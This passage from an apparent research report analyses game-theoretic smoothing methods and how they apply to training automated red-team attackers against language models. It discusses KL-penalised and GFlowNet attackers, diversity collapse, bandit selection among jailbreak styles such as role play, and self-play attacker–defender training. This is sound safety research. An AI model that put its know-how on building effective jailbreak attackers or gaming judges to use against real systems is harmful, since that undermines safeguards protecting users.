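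GPT-Red succeeded against defenders, goals and environments it had not trained on, which is some evidence that red-teaming has useful structure. This success would be hard to explain if strong attacks were scattered as unpredictably as the peaks in Hazan and Koren's landscapes, where practice on one landscape does not help find the peak of another. But the evidence comes only from attacks GPT-Red found, and an attack unlike any of them could still be as hard to find as one of those peaks.

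## What can be perturbed instead of every single strategy?

If strategies are built from shared parts, a player can add random noise to the parts instead of to each strategy. Nobody can list 10¹⁰⁰ attacks, but 333 binary digits can give each one a different label, so a few hundred random numbers might replace 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Several methods use this idea or a similar one, and each requires an additional assumption about the game or the oracle.

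### Noise on shared parts

Dziwoki and Horčík tried this on a game in which one player looks for the route across a grid with the lowest total edge weight and the other multiplies the weight of one edge by ten. A 20 × 20 grid has 760 edges but about 35 billion routes from corner to corner, even counting only those that always head towards the far corner. Each time the first player needed a reply, the program added fresh noise to every edge's weight and found the best route under those weights. As the grids grew, Stochastic Double Oracle with this noise needed fewer rounds than Double Oracle.

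Adding noise to edges differs from giving each route its own noise because two routes that share most of their edges also share most of their noise. A favorable draw therefore raises the perturbed values of many overlapping routes at once.

The bigger-number game shows how this affects the number of rounds. In a version without the bonus, the players write their numbers in binary and the game ends at the first digit where they differ. Suppose the numbers have four digits and the opponent plays 0000. Eight of the winning numbers start with 1, four start with 01, two start with 001, and the last is 0001. All the numbers in a group end the game at the same point, so noise on the reward there changes their rewards by the same amount. Noise of ±0.5 makes each group equally likely to have the highest reward, but the numbers within a group stay tied. If the oracle breaks ties by taking the lowest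 number, it returns 8, 4, 2 or 1, which is 3.75 on average. Separate noise for every number would give an average of 8, and no noise would give 1. The three methods ranked in the same order in the experiments.

Those experiments still used the full payoff table, with the same random number added to every cell in a group, so they measure the effect on the number of rounds but not the computation saved. A standard solver picks the best digit at every point in the game, even points that play never reaches, so it always answers 1111 and would have hidden the difficulty. Dziwoki and Horčík do not prove any results about shared noise.

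### A few random numbers and a matrix

Dudík and colleagues do have a theorem. Their method, Generalized Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, draws N random numbers α₁, …, α_N and gives strategy x the noise

Γ(x, 1)α₁ + Γ(x, 2)α₂ + … + Γ(x, N)α_N.

Γ is a matrix with one row per strategy and entries between 0 and 1. As in Smooth Fictitious Play, the player adds the noise to the total payoffs and picks the strategy with the highest result. The matrix is admissible if no two rows are the same. If each column also has at most κ different values, and these are at least δ apart, the player's regret after T rounds is O(N√(Tκ/δ)).

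The proof shows that one more round of play rarely changes the player's choice. Since all rows differ, the choice can change only if the chosen strategy's entry changes in at least one column. The proof considers one column j at a time and holds the other random numbers fixed. One round changes any total by at most 1, while switching to a different entry changes the noise by at least δ times αⱼ. So the entry can change only if αⱼ falls in one of a few intervals of length about 1/δ, which is unlikely if αⱼ is spread over a much longer range. The result depends on N and κ because there are N columns with at most κ values to consider in each.

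Binary labels satisfy this condition with κ = 2, δ = 1 and N = log₂ n for n strategies. The regret then grows with log n instead of √(log n). With 10¹⁰⁰ attacks, reaching an accuracy of 0.1 takes around 20 million rounds, leaving out constants, compared with 55,000 for Smooth Fictitious Play.

However, an ordinary oracle can't optimise noise attached to arbitrary labels. Dudík and colleagues therefore add a second condition, implementability, which requires each column to match, up to a constant, the payoffs against some weighted list of the opponent's strategies. The player can then produce the noise by adding imaginary opponents to the record, and needs only one ordinary oracle call per round.

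The earlier example with three attacks needs only one column. Against defender 1, attacks A, B and C succeed at rates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. These are three distinct values at least 0.2 apart, so κ = 3 and δ = 0.2. The attacker draws one random number α, behaves as if it had faced defender 1 an extra α times, and asks for a best response.

This attacker will never choose C, because C is not a best response to any mix of real or imaginary defenders. The attacker with separate noise for each attack did find C, so using imaginary defenders instead can keep the regret guarantee but lose the side effect that was most useful for finding failures.

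Dudík and colleagues developed the method for auctions and showed that binary labels are implementable there. Suppose a seller sets a minimum price of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each of two bidders. Four binary digits can describe the nine combinations. The first digit for the first bidder is 0, 1 and 1 at the three price levels. To reproduce these values, the seller imagines that the first bidder has already offered 1/3 three times, 2/3 twice and 1 four times. A minimum price of 1/3 would have earned 3, and the two higher prices would have earned 4 each, which matches the digits plus a constant of 3. With ten bidders and 1,000 price levels, there are 10³⁰ combinations, but the method needs only 100 random numbers.

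### Invented history

*Efficient Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Learning* (Syrgkanis, Krishnamurthy and Schapire, 2016) adds random invented examples to the record of a learner that chooses among rules. A rule takes an input and returns an action, much as a defender takes a prompt and decides whether to answer it.

If a filter blocks every prompt that has a feature on its list, 20 possible features give 1,048,576 filters. Any two filters differ on at least one feature, so they disagree about a prompt that has only that feature. Twenty such prompts, one for each feature, are enough to tell all the filters apart. Syrgkanis and colleagues call such a set a separator. In each round, the learner draws random losses for blocking and for allowing each of the 20 prompts, adds them to the real record, and asks the oracle for the filter with the lowest total loss.

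With a separator of d inputs, K actions and n rules, the regret is O(d^(3/4) √(KT log n)). The learner doesn't need a separator if it knows in advance which inputs will arrive, even if it doesn't know their order or how often each will appear. It then invents losses for those inputs, and the dependence on d falls to d^(1/4). If every round brings a new input, d equals T and the regret grows as T^(3/4), so average regret still goes to zero. Without either condition, no learner can make average regret vanish for some sets of rules that look simple by the usual measures.

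These bounds assume that the learner is told afterwards what loss every action would have given. Syrgkanis and colleagues also treat the case where it observes only the loss of the action it took, which is closer to what a red team sees when it sends an attack. In this case, the regret with a separator is O(T^(2/3) d^(3/4) K √(log n)).

### A random linear term

Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2019), in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle*, put the noise on the coordinates that describe a strategy. Each strategy is a point w in a bounded region of d-dimensional space. In each round, the player draws d random numbers z₁, …, z_d from an exponential distribution and asks the oracle for the point that maximises

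(total payoff of w so far) + z₁w₁ + … + z_d w_d.

The payoffs must be bounded and Lipschitz (a small change in w changes the payoff by at most a proportionately small amount), but they don't have to be convex. If both players do this, their average play reaches an ε-equilibrium in a number of rounds that is polynomial in d and proportional to 1/ε³.

A game with a finite list of strategies also fits this form. Agarwal and colleagues place n strategies at the corners of a cube with log₂ n dimensions, and treat a point inside the cube as a mixture that picks each of a corner's binary digits independently. For 10¹⁰⁰ strategies, this takes 333 coordinates and 333 random numbers.

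This is consistent with Hazan and Koren's proof that best responses alone need about √n time on some games, because their oracle optimises only payoffs, whereas this one also optimises the linear term. In their landscape game, the ordinary oracle could return a winning string one step away. With the linear term, it has to return the winning string with the best random score, which could be anywhere in the cube. Agarwal and colleagues call this a moderate change. That may be true for a general-purpose optimiser, since a linear term hardly makes a non-convex problem harder. But on the landscape game, the oracle now does the hard search instead of the player. No procedure could quickly imitate the stronger oracle using the ordinary one, because that would break Hazan and Koren's limit.

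The randomness matters because, as Agarwal and colleagues show, a fixed penalty on large values of w can leave the player with regret that never vanishes, even though it works well for convex problems.

*Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* (2020) uses a later analysis by Suggala and Netrapalli that improves the regret to O(√(d³T)), which corresponds to about d³/ε² rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 3.7 billion rounds for 333 coordinates and ε = 0.1, and about 10²⁹ for a model with a billion weights.

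The same work shows that only one player needs noise. Its game is between a statistician, who chooses a rule for estimating an unknown quantity, and nature, which chooses the quantity. The space of rules has infinitely many dimensions, so noise on its coordinates would give no guarantee. Nature therefore plays the perturbed best response, and the statistician sees nature's distribution before playing an ordinary best response to it. The bound then doesn't depend on the dimension of the statistician's space. Both oracles may be approximate, but again, running more rounds doesn't remove their errors.

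### A cap on concentration

*Smooth Nash Equilibria* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the equilibrium condition. A distribution over n strategies is σ-smooth if it gives no strategy a probability above 1/(σn). In a σ-smooth equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to a σ-smooth distribution. When σ = 1/n, the cap has no effect and this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When σ = 1, the only σ-smooth distribution is the uniform one. In between, the best smooth reply spreads its probability evenly over the best σ share of the strategies. With σ = 0.01, the attacker's best smooth reply achieves the average success rate of the top 1% of attacks, which may be much lower than that of the single best attack.

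A uniform distribution over all strings would be nearly all gibberish, but Daskalakis and colleagues note that their results carry over to any base distribution, with each strategy's probability capped at 1/σ times its base probability. The base could be the distribution of attacks that a language model writes when asked for them. A penalty for drifting from a reference model also ties an attacker to a base distribution, but it sets no hard cap on how much more likely a strategy can become.

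If the attacker only has to match the average of the best σ share of attacks, the number of rounds needed no longer depends on the number of attacks. In the proof for Smooth Fictitious Play, these attacks start with σ of the total weight instead of 1/n, so log(1/σ) replaces log n. With σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2,540 rounds. Similarly, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that some σ-smooth ε-equilibrium mixes only on the order of log(1/σ)/ε² strategies per player, and that a random pool drawn from the base distribution very probably contains such an equilibrium. For the same σ and ε, we calculate a pool of about two million strategies per player, leaving out a constant.

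They also use sampling to check for an equilibrium. They estimate the best smooth reply by drawing strategies at random and averaging the payoffs of the best σ share. A red team could use this in place of the stopping test that needs a true best response, for example by drawing 10,000 attacks and averaging the payoffs of the top 100. But it would have to try each attack many times. If every attack works 5% of the time and the team tries each one once, about 500 will succeed, and the top 100 will appear to work 100% of the time. The bound on the number of payoffs examined doesn't depend on n, but it is also large, at around 10¹⁹ for σ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and a 10% chance of error.

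The drawback is that the guarantee no longer covers rare attacks. Suppose a group of attacks always works but has a base probability of 1 in 1,000. With σ = 0.01, a smooth attacker can use the group at most 10% of the time, so it adds at most 0.1 to the success rate. If ε is also 0.1, the defender can fail against every attack in the group and still be at an ε-equilibrium.

A smaller σ includes such attacks again. To let the attacker concentrate fully on an attack with a base probability of one in ten billion, σ has to be 10⁻¹⁰. This only triples the number of rounds, to about 7,700, because the number of rounds and the size of the mixture both depend on the logarithm of 1/σ. But someone still has to find the attack, and random sampling would take about ten billion draws, a number that grows in proportion to 1/σ.

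*Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know the base distribution in a related problem. A learner labels inputs that an adversary chooses, and the adversary's distribution in each round must be σ-smooth relative to some fixed base. Earlier methods that relied on an ordinary oracle needed either samples from the base or labels that one of the available rules predicted perfectly. The new method adds a fresh Gaussian number to the label, 1 or −1, of each past input. For a filter, this means retraining on all past prompts with random weights and about 16% of the labels reversed. The method takes one oracle call per round and doesn't require σ or the number of rounds as inputs. GPT-6 Astra proposed the Gaussian version, and the researchers completed the proof with it.

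The regret is about d√(T/σ), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. For the filters with 20 features, d is 20. At σ = 0.01, reaching an average regret of 0.1 then takes around four million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The result applies to one learner facing smooth inputs. Voitovych and colleagues do not prove that two such players reach an equilibrium.

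### Logit responses without a list

The logit response also makes sense when the options form a continuous range. Perkins, Mertikopoulos and Leslie (2014), in *Game-theoretical control with continuous action sets*, replace the sum over strategies with an integral, so that an action a has probability density

exp(u(a)/β) / ∫ exp(u(b)/β) db,

where u is the payoff and β the temperature. If an attack has one setting between 0 and 1 and its success rate equals the setting, an attacker with β = 0.1 picks a setting above 0.9 about 63% of the time.

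Perkins and colleagues' own theorem is about games where the players' interests align, but they report that Perkins and Leslie had already shown that Smooth Fictitious Play converges to a logit equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games whose action sets are continuous and compact (bounded, with their end points included). They don't say how many rounds this takes. They also warn that drawing from the logit distribution can be extremely difficult when the payoff function is complicated. *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* gives this as a reason to prefer added noise, arguing that optimising is usually easier in practice than sampling.

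Rare attacks are a problem here too. Suppose the attack works every time if its setting falls within a window one millionth wide, and never outside it. At β = 0.1, the attacker hits the window about 2% of the time. For the attacker to hit it half the time, β has to fall to 1/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.07. The logarithm of the window's width replaces log n, but the formula assumes that the attacker can already draw from a distribution with a spike one millionth wide.

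### What could a red team randomise?

None of these works deals with red-teaming a language model, so what follows is inference from their theorems.

Putting random weights on past defenders comes closest to the theory. Before each training run, the red team would draw a weight for every saved defender and train the attacker against the weighted mix, as in the method of Dudík and colleagues. The method's guarantee requires that any two attacks differ in success rate by at least δ against at least one saved defender. Nobody has shown this for language models, and two wordings of the same trick might succeed equally often against every saved defender but not against the next one. Even if the condition held for nine defenders with δ = 0.1, the bound would require around 800,000 rounds to bring average regret down to 0.1, ignoring constant factors. Random weights may still be a way to vary an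 attacker's training with little extra compute, but the theorem gives no assurance over the few rounds that a red team can run.

Random weights on harm categories would work like noise on the rewards at the end of a game. The attacker might focus on privacy in one round and on weapons in the next. All attacks within a category would get the same weight, so one trick could win in every category whatever the weights were. Multiplying a reward of zero also has no effect, so a category in which the attacker never succeeds would stay unexplored.

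A red team could instead put random weights on several judges and treat their scores as the columns of Γ. Reinforcement learning can use any reward, so the team wouldn't need to imitate this noise with imaginary defenders. But judges that agree closely can't separate the attacks by much, and the regret bound grows as δ shrinks. A high weight on a judge with a blind spot would also reward the attacker for fooling that judge.

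The linear term suits an attacker with a few adjustable settings, such as the length of a prompt or the number of messages. The attacker would get a random bonus or penalty on each setting, and the developer could train the defender in the ordinary way, since only one player needs noise. With ten settings and ε = 0.1, d³/ε² is 100,000 rounds. The developer would also need to train against the whole distribution of perturbed attacks, which takes many attacker runs for each patch. The theorem assumes that success changes gradually with the settings, which is doubtful for text, because changing one word can change whether a model refuses.

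Random seed prompts correspond to choosing a base distribution. The red team would start each round from a fresh sample of seeds, and the guarantee would cover any adversary who doesn't use particular attacks far more often than those seeds produce them. This plausibly describes ordinary users who run into failures by accident, but it fits deliberate misuse poorly, because someone who finds a working prompt can post it online for thousands of people to send exactly as written.

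## Do language-model attackers already play a smoothed best response?

In theory, many language-model attackers play a modified smoothed best response. Developers often penalise an attacker during training for drifting from a reference model, the language model it started from. The ideal result of that training is a logit response in which each attack is also weighted by how likely the reference model was to write it. In practice, developers often set the penalty so low that even this ideal would be close to an exact best response, and training can further narrow the range of attacks an attacker produces.

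### The solution of penalised training

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the reference model writes attack x, let r(x) be the attack's success rate against the current defender, and let π be the attacker in training. The training objective is

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x)).

The first sum is the attacker's average success rate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the attacker matches the reference model and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the size of the penalty. Now define

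π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(x) and substituting the result into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π*(x)).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is again a KL penalty, which is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof line by line. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence.

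If the reference model were equally likely to write every attack, π₀ would cancel and π* would be the ordinary logit response with temperature β. Otherwise, by the Gumbel-max trick, sampling from π* is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise of scale β to each attack's r(x) + β ln π₀(x) and choosing the attack with the highest total. Unlikely attacks therefore need higher success rates to be chosen as often as likely ones. At β = 0.1, an attack that is ten times less likely under the reference model needs a success rate 0.23 higher.

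A language model that matches π* can draw an attack from it without listing every possible attack, because the model writes one token at a time. In the earlier example with 20-token attacks, drawing one requires computing two million next-token probabilities instead of 10¹⁰⁰ noisy payoffs. This removes the obstacle to playing the smoothed best response, but someone still has to train the model to match π*.

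### What replaces log n

The regret proof for Smooth Fictitious Play needs only one change. Each attack x now starts with a weight of π₀(x) instead of 1, so the weights add up to 1 at the start. After T rounds they add up to at least π₀(x*) exp(ηS*), where x* is the best single attack and S* is its total payoff. The rest of the argument stays the same and gives

S* − G ≤ ln(1/π₀(x*))/η + ηT/8.

A uniform prior over n attacks has π₀(x*) = 1/n, which brings back ln n. If many attacks work equally well, their combined prior probability replaces π₀(x*), much as in smooth equilibria.

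The new term can be smaller or larger than ln n. Suppose the best attack has 20 tokens and the reference model gives each one a probability of 1 in 10. Then ln(1/π₀(x*)) is 46, compared with 230 for an even prior over all 10¹⁰⁰ strings. If the defender's best strategy also has a term of 46, the formula for ε = 0.1 gives about 13,400 rounds instead of 55,000. But if the reference model gives each token a probability of one in a million, the term is 276, and a random string generator would be a better starting point. A red team can calculate this term for any attack it already has, such as one written by a person, to see how unlikely its attacker model was to write that attack before training.

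The bound applies to an attacker that responds to all past defenders, while penalised training usually produces an attacker that responds only to the current one. A red team could fix this by using the previous round's attacker as the reference model. If β is also set to 1/η, the solution of penalised training is exactly one round of exponential weights.

In the 13,400-round example, β would be about 6. One round would then raise the odds of an attack that always works, relative to one that never does, by only 18%. That is too slow for a red team that can run only a dozen rounds, and training errors would carry over from each round to the next.

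### When the prior outweighs success

Suppose three attacks succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and β is 0.1. The table shows how often the ideal attacker uses each one under three priors.

| Prior probabilities | 90% attack | 80% attack | 70% attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 96.3% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 | 6.1% | 20.1% | 73.9% |

In the second row, the reference model gives the best attack the highest probability, and the attacker uses it almost every time. In the third, the reference model gives the worst attack the highest probability, and the attacker still uses that one about three-quarters of the time. With this prior, the attacker needs a temperature of 0.037 or less to use the best attack at least half the time. With the second row's prior, the same temperature would put 99.3% of attempts on the best attack, so no single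 temperature suits both priors.

Smoothing can't recover attacks that the reference model hardly ever writes. Since r(x) is at most 1, the reward can multiply an attack's weight by at most exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If an attack always works but the reference model writes it with probability one in ten billion, the attacker will use it about twice in a million attempts, even if every other attack always fails.

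*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves, for a similar adversarial game, that the penalty prevents mode collapse if the reference model gives every action some probability. This is true in the sense that no action's probability falls to zero. But a red team that makes 10,000 attempts is unlikely to see an attack with a probability of two in a million.

### Sampling temperature and novelty bonuses

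The sampling temperature is a separate setting from β that controls how evenly a trained model spreads probability across possible next tokens, and it has no direct connection to success. In the second row of the table, doubling β to 0.2 changes the shares to 93.9%, 5.7% and 0.4%. If each attack were a single token, doubling the sampling temperature from 1 to 2 would instead give 81.3%, 15.6% and 3.2%. Doubling the temperature has a larger effect because it flattens the reference model's preferences as well as the effect of the reward, which also makes gibberish more likely.

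A novelty bonus changes the reward itself. Zheng and colleagues describe several versions, most of which reward the attacker for prompts that differ from earlier ones in meaning or wording. Payoff noise is as likely to raise an attack's payoff as to lower it, but a novelty bonus always favours attacks unlike those already tried, whether or not the old ones still work.

In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared attackers trained against Gemma 2B, a small safety-trained model. With a drift penalty but no novelty bonus, 98% of the attacker's prompts worked on Gemma 2B, but they were almost identical, and none worked on nine of ten other models. With a drift penalty, a novelty bonus and an entropy bonus, none of the prompts worked on any model.

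### Training for proportions

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are models trained to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. In the usual version for language models, the training loss for attack x is

(ln Z + ln π(x) − ln R(x))²,

where R(x) is the reward and Z is a learned estimate of the total reward of all attacks. If the attacker writes x more often than R(x)/Z, training on x lowers its probability, however well it works. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps favouring attacks that score above average.

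If R(x) is just the success rate, the three attacks get shares of 37.5%, 33.3% and 29.2%. Spreading probability this evenly becomes a problem when bad attacks vastly outnumber good ones. Suppose 1,000 attacks score 0.9 and a million gibberish prompts score 0.2 each, because the judge is unreliable on gibberish. The attacker would write a good attack only 0.4% of the time.

Lee and colleagues defined their target distribution by multiplying a power of the judge's score by a power of the reference model's probability. If the second power is 1, the target has the same form as π*, with the logarithm of the judge's score as the reward. They also note that, for text, GFlowNets are equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. GFlowNets can therefore target the same distribution as penalised training, but they use a different training method and can reuse stored attacks.

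These attackers also inherit the reference model's prior. Lee and colleagues give an example of two grammatical prompts with nearly the same harmfulness score. The reference model's log scores are −26 for the shorter prompt and −83 for the longer one, which contributes a factor of about 10²⁵ in favour of the shorter prompt.

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, measured how much this matters. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker against a defender of the same size, generated 1,024 attacks, then grouped the successful attacks by meaning and counted the groups. They tested both the usual GFlowNet and a version that compares attacks in pairs, so that Z cancels out.

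| Reward | Usual GFlowNet | Pairwise version |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Score times reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Score, if the whole prompt is likely enough | 65 | 78 |
| Score, if its least likely tokens are likely enough | 67 | 108 |

With the judge's score alone, both attackers ended up writing gibberish, which the judge sometimes scored at 0.2 or 0.3. Multiplying the score by the reference probability stopped the gibberish but also removed most of the variety. The last two rows use the reference model only to filter out gibberish. It doesn't rank the prompts that pass, so common wordings get no advantage over unusual ones. This is good evidence that the prior itself can limit what an attacker finds.

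The full method, which also ignores small differences in reward, found 134 groups of attacks and had a per-attack ASR of 93%. An attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had an ASR of 92% but found only three groups. The exact counts depend on how similar two attacks must be to share a group.

A red team can also change what the attacker imitates. After GFlowNet training, Lee and colleagues went back to the original model and trained it to imitate every stored attack that passed two thresholds, weighting each attack equally. Against Gemma 2B, this raised the share of working attacks from 12% to 85%. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) trains the attacker on known attacks first, to teach it what a successful attack looks like. That should make similar attacks more likely, but it won't necessarily help with unfamiliar ones.

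### How much trained attackers narrow

*Learning to Attack and Defend* reported that attackers lose diversity when they train alongside a defender. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced this in three runs with a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender. At each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. Only successful attacks earned a reward, and the drift penalty was 0.005. The defender trained after every second attacker update.

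To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. A separate model turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Tava then calculated the average distance between attacks on the same request and compared it with the untrained attacker's average. After 24 attacker updates, the three runs retained 63%, 61% and 63% of the original diversity. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack beat the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

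Diversity didn't fall steadily, and in one run it had risen to 166% of its starting value after two updates. Attacks also got longer, and longer attacks tend to look more alike by this measure. Among attacks of similar length, the figures were 71%, 68% and 72%, so length explains only part of the decline. Tava stopped after seeing that diversity had fallen far enough, which makes the reported confidence intervals somewhat optimistic.

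In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava looked for the cause by comparing three versions of the training, each run once.

| | Both sides train | Defender frozen | Both train, attacker's learning rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained after 12 updates | 89% | 50% | 99.5% |
| Diversity retained after 24 updates | 55% | 52% | 70.5% |
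| ASR per attack after 24 updates, against the original defender | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed even when the defender never changed, so the defender's adaptation can't be the only cause. Training the defender seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. The timing is uncertain, though, because the first two runs already differed by 16 percentage points after two updates with identical settings.

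Tava traces the narrowing mainly to the success-only reward. In all 72 updates from the earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks on the same requests. New attacks were also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous batch had succeeded. Training on successes therefore pulls the attacker towards a region where more attacks succeed. Tava did not test this explanation by changing the reward, so the evidence for it is correlational.

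### Low temperature or imperfect training?

Narrowing doesn't by itself show that training missed the ideal. If we treat Tava's penalty of 0.005 as the temperature, an advantage of 10 percentage points multiplies an attack's weight by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Tava's method also divides rewards by their spread within each group of 16, which makes the effective temperature lower still. An attacker that reached the ideal would therefore play almost an exact best response.

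In the follow-up's run where both sides trained, 83% to 88% of late attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. If the reference model had used the opening 10% of the time, a logit response to those success rates would use it 23% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and almost always at 0.005. The trained attacker was in between, so a perfect optimiser with the same penalty might have concentrated even more on that opening.

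*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also blames the objective, arguing that maximising average reward pushes a model towards collapse, while a drift penalty only opposes that push and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so an attack that the model uses twice as often receives half the reward each time. This leads to the same reward-proportional shares as a GFlowNet, and it would need some protection against gibberish for the same reason.

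Training can also miss the ideal because it learns only from the attacks it samples. If a type of attack makes up 2% of what the attacker writes, it is absent from 72% of groups of 16. Training on those groups can raise the probability of other types but can't reward this one. Attacks that succeed equally often keep their reference-model proportions in the ideal solution, but in real training one of them may disappear by chance.

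Tava's first three runs are at least consistent with this. Attacks framed as fiction or hypotheticals made up 79% of successes at the end of one run, 63% in another and 32% in the third. For a fixed defender, the penalised objective has only one optimum, so perfect training would produce the same mix of attacks in every run. But each run also trained its own defender, which may explain some of the difference.

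As with random testing, an attacker is unlikely to sample a very rare attack even once. Each of Tava's first three runs produced only 36,864 training attacks.

### Attackers without a drift penalty

Zheng and colleagues list the drift penalty among the essentials for training an attacker, but their own experiment only weakly supports this. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with a novelty bonus and a penalty of 0.001. Removing only the penalty left the combined score for harmfulness and novelty about the same. The score fell sharply only when they also stopped using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. LoRA may have kept the attacker close enough to its starting point without a penalty. We also can't infer much about larger penalties from this experiment, since 0.001 is too low to provide much smoothing.

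*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) dropped the penalty to save computation and got variety by training ten attackers, one for each style on a fixed list that includes role play, slang and historical scenarios. During an attack, a bandit algorithm (a rule for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs) picks which attacker to use next.

They tried two rules. The greedy rule uses the most successful style so far 90% of the time and a random style otherwise. The optimistic rule, called UCB, gives a larger bonus to styles it has tried less often. Neither is a logit response, but with only ten styles a red team could easily add separate noise to each one, as Smooth Fictitious Play requires.

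Against Llama 3.1 8B, they measured the share of harmful requests on which a single attack succeeded:

| | Random style | Style chosen by greedy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without reinforcement learning | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Attackers with reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 58.7% |

Choosing the style well added 12 percentage points for the untrained attacker but only 3 for the trained ones. With one attempt per request against GPT-4o, the greedy rule succeeded on 37% of requests and UCB on 30%. With ten attempts, UCB reached 93% and the greedy rule 86%. UCB spread its attempts more evenly, using no style more than 24% of the time, while the greedy rule used slang for 46% of its attempts. Against GPT-4o mini, however, the greedy rule was slightly ahead with ten attempts, at 94% to 92%. Any response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success in these tests, so all the figures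 are probably too high.

A bandit over styles can keep the attacker from settling on role play alone, but it can't stop the role-play attacker from writing the same scene every time. Ziakas and colleagues measured how evenly attempts were spread across styles, which doesn't capture repetition within a style. The bandit also can't pick a style that was left off the list, because that style has a prior of zero.

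## What have experiments with adapting attackers and defenders found?

Four studies published between 2023 and 2026 trained attackers and defenders against each other. Attackers tended to keep more variety when they faced several different defenders, while results with a single adapting defender were mixed. None of the four studies varied payoff noise or temperature while both sides were training. The closest test added randomness to an attacker facing a fixed defender. The attacker's variety increased slightly, and its success rate fell by about ten percentage points.

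### A population on each side

Ma and colleagues used PSRO to solve what they call the Red Teaming Game, apparently the first direct use of the method in red-teaming. Their attackers, defenders and toxicity judge were all 3-billion-parameter models. Each conversation had three turns. The first attack came from a human-written dataset, and the attacker wrote the other two. Each round of PSRO added one attacker and one defender.

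After 15 rounds, exploitability had fallen from 6.2 to about 0.8 on the judge's toxicity scale. The success rate of the human-written opening attacks fell from 52% to 1%, but the attackers' own messages still succeeded about 10% of the time in the final pairing. The exploitability figures depend on how good the trained replies were, so the true values may be higher. Fifteen rounds is also too few for the theorem on Smooth Fictitious Play to be useful.

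The method does alter the attacker's payoff before choosing a reply, but the change isn't random. Each new attacker maximises

payoff + τ × (diversity of the population with this attacker added),

where diversity measures how far apart the attackers' outputs are in meaning, and τ is an adjustable weight. Ma and colleagues prove that play approaches an equilibrium if τ shrinks to zero. They don't prove how quickly, so there is no counterpart to the log n result.

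To measure the effect of the population, they also trained attackers and defenders against a single fixed opponent. The table shows the average toxicity of the resulting conversations, with scores above zero counted as harmful.

| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed attacker | Trained against the fixed attacker | −9.65 |
| From the population | Trained against the fixed attacker | +7.43 |
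| Trained against the fixed defender | The fixed defender | +10.02 |
| Trained against the fixed defender | From the population | −6.90 |

A model trained against one opponent easily beat that opponent but lost to a model from the population. Some of the population's advantage may come from the diversity bonus, so we can't tell from the table exactly how much the varied opponents contributed.

Ma and colleagues then tried two attackers from the population on eight open models, all larger than the attackers. On all eight, the attacker from round 12 had a higher success rate by the third turn than the attacker trained against a fixed defender. The rates were 56% and 19% on OpenChat 3.5, for example, and 13% and 3% on the largest Llama 2 model. The attacker from round 5 outperformed the fixed-defender attacker on only three of the models. Every attacker started from the same fine-tuned model,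 so the round-12 attacker's advantage didn't come from eleven earlier rounds of training. It trained against a different mix of defenders, but luck may also have contributed, since there was only one attacker from each round.

The attackers also specialised. Across five of them, the share of prompts about violence ranged from 1% to 26%. Each attacker was responding to a different mix of opponents, so a population can be varied even if every member is close to an exact best response.

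### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues trained a single model as both attacker and defender at the same time. They did this with five Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The attacker rewrites a seed request, which may be harmful or benign, and wins if the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a benign one. Before writing its message, each role writes out reasoning that the other role never sees.

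By the end of training, an attacker trained against a defender that never changed used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker never used any one tactic in more than 30% of its attacks. Its effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rare ones, was 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the attacker facing the fixed defender. Its attacks were also 17.8% more diverse in meaning.

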